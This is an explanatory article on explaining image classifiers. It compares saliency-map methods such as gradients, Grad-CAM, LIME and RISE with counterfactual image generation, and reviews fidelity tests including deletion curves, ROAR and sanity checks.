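# Comparing counterfactual and saliency explanations of image classifiers: fidelity, readability and computation cost

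## Saliency maps, counterfactual images and the three criteria

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or dog, or healthy or diseased. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. People can't interpret these weights individually, so researchers have developed methods to explain a trained network's individual decisions. Two common kinds of explanation are saliency maps and counterfactual images. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that shows how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output. A counterfactual image is an edited version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Ideally, the edit changes only the features that the decision depends on.

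### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, close to 200,000 values in all. From these the network computes one number per class, the logit or class score, and a function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a class $c$ with logit $s_c$ the probability is

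$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier's decision is the class with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for first place.

Many explanation methods also need the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. Each entry of the gradient is the change in the logit divided by a tiny change in one pixel value, with all other pixel values held fixed. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes the entries for every pixel value. Developers also use backpropagation to train the network, but in training the weights change while the pictures stay fixed, rather than the reverse.

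### One face, two explanations

CelebA is a public collection of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, including "smiling". In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network on that label. Suppose this classifier correctly labels a photograph of a smiling woman, and we want to know why.

A saliency map can be made with the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), by computing the gradient of the "smiling" logit with respect to the pixel values, ignoring the signs, and keeping the largest of the three colour entries at each pixel. The paper starts from a linear classifier, in which the size of each pixel value's weight measures its importance. Close to any given picture, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the gradient supplies that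 function's weights. The paper uses the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. If the classifier uses the mouth, the map should be bright around the mouth, but this doesn't show whether the classifier responds to visible teeth, raised corners or lipstick.

A counterfactual image for the same photograph might show the same woman with her lips closed and level, which the classifier would label "not smiling". The class that the counterfactual image is meant to receive is called the target class. There is only one possible target when the classifier has two classes, but when it has more, the explanation depends on which target is chosen. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that identifies a bird as a crested auklet. A heatmap might mark the crown, the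 slender neck and the coloured beak, but this does little to explain why the network did not predict "red-faced cormorant", because the two species share many of those features. With the cormorant as the target class, the paper's method singles out the beak.

Some methods combine the two kinds of explanation. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) derives importance scores from a counterfactual face by measuring how much attributes such as glasses or lipstick changed from the original. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient heatmap to determine which part of the picture can be edited to make a counterfactual.

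### The search for a counterfactual image

Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for a candidate edit, $f$ for the classifier's decision and $y'$ for the target class. The search for a counterfactual is then an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the edit changes the image, for instance as the sum of absolute differences between pixel values. The set $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold, the images that could plausibly occur, as opposed to arbitrary arrays of pixels. Bender and colleagues state the problem in this form for a two-class classifier.

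An earlier and very influential version did not include $\mathcal{M}$. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, minimised $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ is a numerical output, and raised $\lambda$ until that output was close enough to the target. They tried it on tabular data, and even there the search could produce impossible values. On records of law students, with race coded as 0 or 1, a plain squared distance produced counterfactual students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4.

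The problem is much worse with images, because the nearest picture on the other side of the decision boundary usually looks the same as the original. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly or meaninglessly that people see no relevant change but the classifier changes its answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large classifier at the time, by moving every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign. That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image file.

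Their explanation is that many small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in its worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, an assumed average weight size of 0.01 and the 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image, the score moves by almost 14, which is more than enough to overturn a confident decision. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.03, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. Invisible edits that flip the class are therefore plentiful but hard to find by chance, and a search that minimises distance is very good at finding them. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem at once. They called the smallest class-changing perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and thought more research was needed before anyone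 could rely on counterfactuals for natural images.

The manifold condition is the usual remedy. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) state the problem without this condition and note that the solution is then an adversarial example. They also state it with the condition, requiring the edited image to have at least a minimum probability under the true distribution of the target class. Nobody can write that distribution down, but the idea is workable because plausible images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. Goldwasser and Hooker point to StyleGAN, an image generator that by default describes a picture with 512 numbers. A generator like this can stand in for $\mathcal{M}$.

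Many recent methods generate counterfactual images with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images step by step. They add noise to the input photograph, then use the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising towards the target class, so that the result still looks like a photograph.

The remedy is only partial because, as Bender and colleagues point out, classifiers also have local quirks among realistic images, and a minimal edit can exploit these just as it exploits invisible noise. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator and found that when they rewarded it for staying close to the original photograph, it began to add imperceptible noise that changed the class. The smallest edit also may not be what a reader wants. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, Bender and colleagues prefer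 one decisive change to the mouth over a faint change to many unrelated pixels, even if the faint change is smaller overall.

### Fidelity, readability and cost

In 1993 William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who worked on expert systems (programs that reason from explicitly coded knowledge), listed five criteria for explanations: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. Bender and colleagues applied the first three to counterfactual images in detail. All five also apply to saliency maps, and they can be reduced, without much loss, to fidelity, readability and computation cost.

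Fidelity is how correctly an explanation shows what the classifier responds to. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, argued that explanation text must come from the same knowledge the program used to solve the problem, because text written in advance becomes inaccurate as the program changes. For a counterfactual image, Bender and colleagues require a plausible edit to which the classifier responds strongly, and not just because of a local quirk. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a faithful explanation describes the model's own decision process, which may differ from the correct argument for the task. For example, if a classifier recognises smiles by the photographer's watermark, a faithful explanation would identify the watermark as the basis for its decision.

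Readability is how easily and correctly a person can draw conclusions about the classifier from the explanation. It covers understandability, which Bender and colleagues interpret as changing only a few meaningful features at a time. It also covers sufficiency, though the fit is less neat. They take sufficiency to mean enough information to act on, so they generate several different counterfactuals per image. For their smiling classifier, this produced two kinds of image that were no longer classified as "smiling", one with heavy make-up over the smile and one with a black outline around the face and the smile untouched. A reader who saw only one of these would understand the classifier only partly. Wachter and colleagues note more generally that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

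Computation cost covers the remaining two items, construction overhead and efficiency. Construction overhead is what someone must build or train before producing the first explanation, such as a diffusion model for the relevant kind of image. Efficiency concerns generation time, which is how long it takes to produce one explanation once all models are ready.

Published comparisons use terms inconsistently, especially "fidelity". The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) found that authors often use fidelity, faithfulness and truthfulness interchangeably, and that some also require an explanation to capture everything the model does. In work on image generation, "fidelity" commonly refers to picture quality. Sevellec and colleagues, for example, describe the fidelity of a rival method as limited by how well its image encoder reconstructs the input. Below, "fidelity" always concerns the classifier,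 and "realism" means how much a generated image looks like a real image of its kind. Chowdhury and colleagues also list the two as separate desirable properties.

### How the criteria come apart

An edit to the smiling woman's photograph can be too small for anyone to see and still change the classifier's output to "not smiling". Such an edit takes little computation and is a complete success if we count only changed decisions, but a reader learns nothing from it. Whether it also fails on fidelity depends on the case. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s with a perturbation that exactly matched the sign pattern of its weights, which raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a narrow sense the perturbation was as faithful to the classifier as possible, but people could not recognise anything in it to do with 3s and 7s.

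The edit is often unfaithful in deep networks as well. Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA faces, made it correlate with smiling, and trained a classifier on these images. DiME, a diffusion-based method, changed the classifier's decision in 88.5% of attempts. They then tested the successful edits on a second network, trained from a different random start to imitate the first, and only 12.4% changed its decision too. Some loss is expected because the copy is imperfect, but 55.9% of the successful edits from ACE, another diffusion-based method, changed the second network's decision in the same test. Most of DiME's edits seem to have exploited quirks of the first network's particular weights.

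A counterfactual edit that looks good can mislead the reader more than one that is too subtle to see. Suppose the classifier has learned to use both the mouth and the tag, and the counterfactual closes the woman's mouth flawlessly but leaves the tag in place. If that changes the decision, the reader will conclude that the classifier relies on the mouth and will miss the important flaw, which is its use of the tag. Bender and colleagues argue that a low-quality image that exposes the feature in use is more useful than a high-quality one that does not.

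He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, generate realistic medical counterfactuals without consulting the classifier. Their method learns what distinguishes two sets of images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swaps only that. They present the resulting insensitivity to classifier biases as an advantage, and it may well be one for someone studying the disease. But it is a serious defect for someone auditing a classifier, because the method would give the same explanation for a classifier that relies on the anatomy and one that relies on a hospital's label on the scan.

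Finally, a faithful and readable explanation can still come too late to be useful. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) lists delivery at the right moment among its requirements for systems that explain themselves. Sevellec and colleagues name interactive decision support as a use that needs quick answers, and they left DiME and ACE out of their experiments because both need too much computation to run at scale. The method of Zeng and colleagues produced 1,000 counterfactuals for a CelebA smiling classifier in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each, not counting the training of its generative model. At that rate, an audit of 10,000 faces takes a little over an hour. A method that needed a minute per image would take a week, which an auditor might accept, but a doctor with a patient in the room would probably not wait even a minute for one explanation.

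## Producing saliency maps and testing their fidelity

There are two common ways to make a saliency map. Gradient-based methods use derivatives from backpropagation, while perturbation-based methods hide parts of the image and record how the classifier's output changes. Most comparisons include some of these six baselines: the gradient-based methods plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and the perturbation-based methods LIME and RISE.

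### Gradient-based methods

The plain gradient gives each pixel a score, and Simonyan and colleagues interpret the bright pixels in the resulting map as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. For deep networks, this interpretation has two known weaknesses, noise and saturation.

The noise is easy to see, because plain gradient maps are usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed a single pixel's derivative while they moved a photograph towards a version that looked identical, and the derivative fluctuated sharply along the way. Their remedy is to make $n$ noisy copies of the picture, compute the gradient map $M_c$ of each copy, and average the maps:

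$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad still scores individual pixels. It relies on the plausible but unproven assumption that the fluctuations in the gradient carry no meaning, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that scattered pixels might really be central to a decision. They also compared the maps by eye, so their results are better evidence of readability than of fidelity.

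Saturation is harder to spot. Once visible teeth have raised the "smiling" score to its maximum, showing slightly more or less of them barely changes it, so the gradient is close to zero even though the score depends on the teeth. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give $x$ no credit.

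Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the picture $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between the two. With $F$ as the network's output, pixel value $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixel values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the picture matches the baseline, so black pixels get an attribution of zero when the baseline is black. Smilkov and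 colleagues point out that multiplying by the input in this way would leave a black ball on a white background unmarked.

Grad-CAM is much coarser. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image and produce a stack of grids called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, on the assumption that it offers the best compromise between meaningful patterns and information about position. They average the gradient of the logit $s_c$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, which gives that pattern a weight, and then add up the weighted maps:

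$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only evidence in favour of the class. For VGG-16, an older, widely used network, the map is a 14 by 14 grid. Each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and enlarging the grid makes it look smooth without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map can locate the cat in a picture without showing why the network chose "tiger cat".

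### Methods that hide parts of the picture

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the classifier's outputs. LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of patches, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the class probability from the patches that remain. The fit minimises

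$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the class probability, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list with a 0 for each missing patch and a 1 for each remaining one. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, so closer copies count for more. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, and LIME limits how many patches can have a nonzero coefficient.

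The method assumes that the effects of the patches roughly add up, and that hiding patches can reveal which feature the model uses. The second assumption fails in a case Ribeiro and colleagues describe, where a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" responds to a tint that covers every patch.

RISE uses neither superpixels nor a linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start each mask as a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They multiply the picture by thousands of such masks, run the classifier on every result, and average the masks in proportion to the class probability that each one produced:

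$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M] \, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i) \, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a pixel and $M_i(\lambda)$ is the fraction of its brightness that mask $i$ leaves. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) offers a simpler reading. If we ignore the smoothing, a pixel's score is the classifier's average output over all masked pictures that keep the pixel. On a 224-pixel image one cell of the grid spans 32 pixels, so neighbouring pixels mostly appear and disappear together and share the credit.

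### Deletion and insertion curves

Saliency maps can't be checked directly because nobody knows exactly which pixels a deep network uses. Researchers usually test a map by altering the image in the order the map suggests and measuring how the classifier's output changes. The deletion test, which is closely related to an older procedure called pixel flipping, removes pixels from the most to the least important and records the probability of the original class after every step. If the map is right, the probability should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the probability curve.

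The calculation for the smiling woman uses invented probabilities to compare two saliency maps, one that ranks the mouth pixels first and one that ranks the pixels at random.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smiling", mouth first | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Smiling", random order | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

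The trapezoidal rule joins the points with straight lines. With steps of 0.2, the area is 0.2 times the sum of the probabilities, with the first and last halved. For the mouth map this gives 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.305. The random order gives 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.545. A lower area is better, so the mouth map scores clearly better than the random order.

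The insertion test instead starts from an uninformative canvas and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on the ResNet50 classifier using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. RISE scored best on both, with a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

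The deletion test may have favoured RISE, because RISE makes its maps by darkening pixels to zero and the test also removed pixels by setting them to zero. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeat the general criticism that a test that removes pixels in a certain way favours methods that remove them the same way internally.

Published areas under the curve are comparable only when the protocols match. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for instance, deletes the *least* relevant pixels first and stops at 90%, so a higher deletion score is better. It also measures the horizontal axis in percent, which puts its scores on a different scale from those in the example above.

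### Pictures unlike any in the training data

A photograph with a fifth of its pixels blacked out doesn't look like anything in an ordinary training set. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the score might drop simply because the network was not trained on such images, whatever the missing pixels showed. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from a bad map or a misbehaving model, so they argued from axioms such as completeness.

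Suppose that, in the worked example, grey patches confuse the classifier wherever they fall, so that the probability drops to 0.20 at the first step and to 0.10 at every later one. The area is then 0.205 for both orders, so the test no longer distinguishes a good map from a random one.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, observed something very close to this with breast MRI scans. Their classifier is built on a vision transformer, a network that cuts images into patches and uses learned "attention" weights to combine information across them. They ran the deletion test with four kinds of infill. Black and white were values outside the range of the test scans, and a third infill was the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement pixels because it removes the patch from the network's computation. These are some of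 their deletion areas, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black infill, the four methods are practically level with random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, all four beat it easily. The order of the methods hardly changes in these figures, and the two leaders swap places by less than the width of the confidence intervals, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the infill. The infill instead affects whether the test can detect any difference at all. The study covers one classifier with a modest accuracy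 of 57% on 116 test scans, so which methods win matters less than how random order scores. A deletion area of 0.35 is no better than chance with one infill and a very good result with another, so we can't interpret it without a random baseline.

Attention masking works only for transformers. For other networks, the tester has to fill the removed pixels with something, and each choice has side effects. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that the classifier may label an oval region restored onto a plain canvas as a balloon, so they started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids the sharp edges. They did not use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. The ROAD test fills each removed region with a noisy interpolation of the neighbouring pixels, which leaves fewer visible edges. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages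 its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred infill. This reduces the effect of any one infill, but the average still includes any infill that can't separate good maps from random ones.

### Retraining after removal

A more radical solution is to retrain the network on the damaged images so that they are familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a saliency map for every image, removes the top-ranked fraction of pixels from both the training and test sets, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and removal level to average out the effect of random initialization. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels held information that the new network could not get from the remaining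 ones.

A test on artificial data showed why retraining helps. It used a deliberately bad ranking that put all the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early as inputs were removed in that order, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

ROAR has a serious limitation as a test of fidelity, however, because the retrained networks are not the classifier that the map explains. Suppose the original smile classifier uses only the mouth. If we remove the mouth from every picture, a new network may learn to recognise smiles from the cheeks and be almost as accurate, so a map that correctly highlighted the mouth would score poorly on ROAR. The 2018 benchmark paper describes a version of this problem, in which several inputs are fully redundant and accuracy may not fall until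 all of them are gone.

ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. To test whether Grad-CAM's smoothness was responsible, the paper smoothed the maps of its own method, and the results rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. A likely reason is that a network can reconstruct missing pixels from their neighbours when they are scattered, but not when they form a solid block. Integrated Gradients may therefore be much more faithful than its ROAR curve suggests.

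Despite these problems, ROAR can help compare variants of one method. *GANMEX* (2020) replaced the black baseline with a realistic image of another class, made by an image generator. The resulting maps did better under ROAR than maps made with a baseline of zeros.

### Randomising the network or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests saliency maps by altering the classifier rather than the pictures. The parameter test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures, and its maps should differ from those of a network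 trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed when the weights became random. Its maps are particularly crisp, so someone judging by eye would probably have preferred it to the methods that passed. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

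The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but with absolute values it stayed high and the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. This is partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the picture's structure appears in the map even when the gradient is meaningless.

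*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. It used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these as well. Its failure in 2018 may therefore be a result of testing on photographs with one central object, where an outline of the object is a reasonable map for almost any classifier. Passing is also weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that explained nothing and only turned the network's weights into a random pattern of dots would still change completely under randomisation.

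### Comparing the map with a known region

Localisation tests compare saliency maps with outlines or boxes that people have drawn around objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the right object. On the standard PASCAL VOC photo collection, Petsiuk and colleagues report 87.3% hits for RISE with VGG-16, against 80.0% for the best of the competing methods, all of which need access to the network's internals. A stricter test turns the map into a box and compares it with the human annotation. Selvaraju and colleagues drew the box around the largest connected group of cells above 15% of a Grad-CAM map's maximum. The box or the class was wrong for 56.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient.

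Localisation tests take little computation and are easy to understand, but they measure fidelity only if the classifier relies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A faithful saliency map would mark the road, which would lower its localisation score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that exploit context, and reports localisation and deletion scores as complementary measures.

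The test is much more informative if the experimenter decides which region matters. The 2021 revision of the sanity checks used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The correct region was therefore different for each network, although the pictures were the same. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object. But maps that succeed when the evidence is in separate places can still fail on ordinary photographs, where the evidence overlaps.

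### How far the metrics agree

The broadest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), tested 17 saliency methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, and produced about 327,000 maps. Many of the metrics measure fidelity, and these often give contradictory rankings. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked 5th of 17 by insertion but 14th by deletion. LRP Attention, a method for transformers, ranked first by pixel flipping and by ROAD but last by a sufficiency metric.

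Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed more than random rankings would. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and a simple occlusion method, the spread of ranks was significantly smaller than expected by chance in only about 27% of cases. This figure covers robustness and complexity metrics as well as fidelity. The metrics mostly agreed on some other methods. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, was consistently among the best for fidelity and robustness.

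LIME ranked last of the 17 methods by both insertion and deletion on images, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues found that it narrowly beat Grad-CAM on both. The two studies used different classifiers and settings, and Klein and colleagues note that LIME depends heavily on how well the patches suit the image. Interpreting a LIME result therefore requires knowing how the image was divided. However, Klein and colleagues found that rankings were usually similar across datasets and networks when the type of input stayed the same. The choice of metric seems to cause more confusion than the choice of images.

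More recent work has narrowed the disagreement without removing it. In the MRI study, with attention masking throughout, Grad-SAM clearly beat random order by deletion (0.412 against 0.512, where lower is better) but barely by insertion (0.525 against 0.505, where higher is better). Poolpol and colleagues also found that some comparisons were uneven, because certain attention-based maps are the same for every class while Grad-CAM's are specific to one. Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from this class-specific information, since averaging its maps over all the classes raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of a simple attention map.

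Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that measurement error does not fully explain such conflicts. They prove that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to a selected part of the input. Sufficiency is the drop in class probability when only that part is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when that part is removed, so higher is better.

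Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as an invented example with the smiling woman shows. Suppose the classifier uses her mouth, her eyes and a copyright tag that carries much the same information as the mouth. It gives a probability of 0.95 for the full picture, 0.50 for the mouth alone and 0.20 for the eyes alone. The probability is still 0.90 without the mouth, because the classifier can use the tag instead, but it is 0.60 without the eyes. The mouth is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only the mouth lowers the probability by 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the eyes. The eyes are better by comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers it by 0.35, compared with 0.05 for the mouth. Both results are correct. Insertion resembles sufficiency and deletion resembles comprehensiveness, so we should expect the two curves to disagree when a classifier has redundant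 evidence.

An average over metrics therefore has no clear meaning unless someone first decides what the map is supposed to show. An auditor who wants to know what would happen if the tag disappeared should give more weight to deletion. Insertion is more relevant if the question is whether the tag alone is enough to produce a "smiling" label.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues found median rank correlations below 0.5 between saliency methods that people treat as interchangeable. The 2026 paper notes that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output with the same baseline before interpreting a difference between their maps.

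Adding more metrics of the same kind is unlikely to settle the matter. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics and found some so highly correlated that they may be redundant. When they added dummy maps, such as random ones, the rankings showed limits to the metrics' reliability. A good fidelity score also does not guarantee a useful map, since Colin and colleagues found that none of the fidelity metrics they examined predicted how much a method helped people.

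### What a heatmap cannot express

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap leaves out a lot, because it has only one number for each location. A gradient has a sign, but it refers to brightness, not to a feature a person would name. Smilkov and colleagues use a ball as an example. On a dark background, making a white ball brighter raises the "ball" score, while on a bright background, making a dark ball darker raises it. The gradient is positive in the first case and negative in the second, although the ball is evidence for the class in both. They found that ImageNet maps were clearer without the signs, and many published maps leave them out. The map of Simonyan and colleagues also keeps only the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, so it doesn't show whether more red or less blue would raise the score. Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, and RISE can't represent it as a negative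 number, because its scores are averages of probabilities.

Even a map with reliable signs could fail to separate two features that occupy the same pixels. Suppose a classifier of ripe tomatoes receives a picture of a long red pepper. The red colour raises the "tomato" logit by 3 and the long shape lowers it by 2. If we grey out the pepper, both effects vanish and the logit falls by 1, so a method that hides whole objects gives the pepper a score of +1. A second classifier that ignores shape and adds just 1 for redness would get the same score. Integrated Gradients has finer resolution, but if the background has no effect and the baseline scores the same as the greyed-out picture, its attributions over the pepper must, by completeness, add up to 1 for both classifiers.

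*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes this as a general limit of saliency maps, which show which regions of an image a model uses but not which features it uses there. To tell the two tomato classifiers apart, we have to change one feature and keep the other fixed. Painting the pepper green without altering its shape lowers the first classifier's logit by 3 and the second's by 1.

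## Generating counterfactual images

A counterfactual method starts with only the classifier and the picture, so it has to find an edit such as painting the pepper green while keeping its shape without being told that colour matters. Early methods changed pixels directly or copied regions from other photographs. Later methods search for the edit with a generative model, usually a diffusion model since DiME appeared in 2022.

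### Editing pixels and swapping regions

The search that Wachter and colleagues tried on tabular data can be applied directly to pixels, but with an ordinary classifier it produces adversarial examples. Goyal and colleagues considered this approach in 2019 and thought it unlikely to give interpretable results, because there are so many ways to change an image.

Pixel edits make more sense if the classifier is robust, meaning its developers also trained it on adversarial examples with the correct labels. But in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out that robust training is more complex and often makes classifiers much less accurate. The edits also explain the robust classifier, so they are little help to someone who has to audit the ordinary one.

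Goyal and colleagues instead copy material from a second photograph, one that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They divide the network in two. The early layers, $\phi$, turn a picture into a grid of cells that each describe one patch, and the later layers turn the grid into class probabilities. For an original picture $x$ and a target-class picture $r$, the edited grid is

$$\phi^* = (1-a)\odot\phi(x) + a\odot P\,\phi(r)$$

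The vector $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and the matrix $P$ rearranges the cells of $r$ so that any cell can go in any position. The aim is to change the decision with as few replacements as possible. There are too many combinations of replacements to test them all, so the method tries each possible replacement of one cell, keeps the one that raises the target class's probability most, and repeats until the decision changes. On a 7 by 7 grid, each round takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials. A quicker version finds each replacement by gradient ascent, and on bird photographs it reached the same solution as trying every replacement in each round in 80% of cases.

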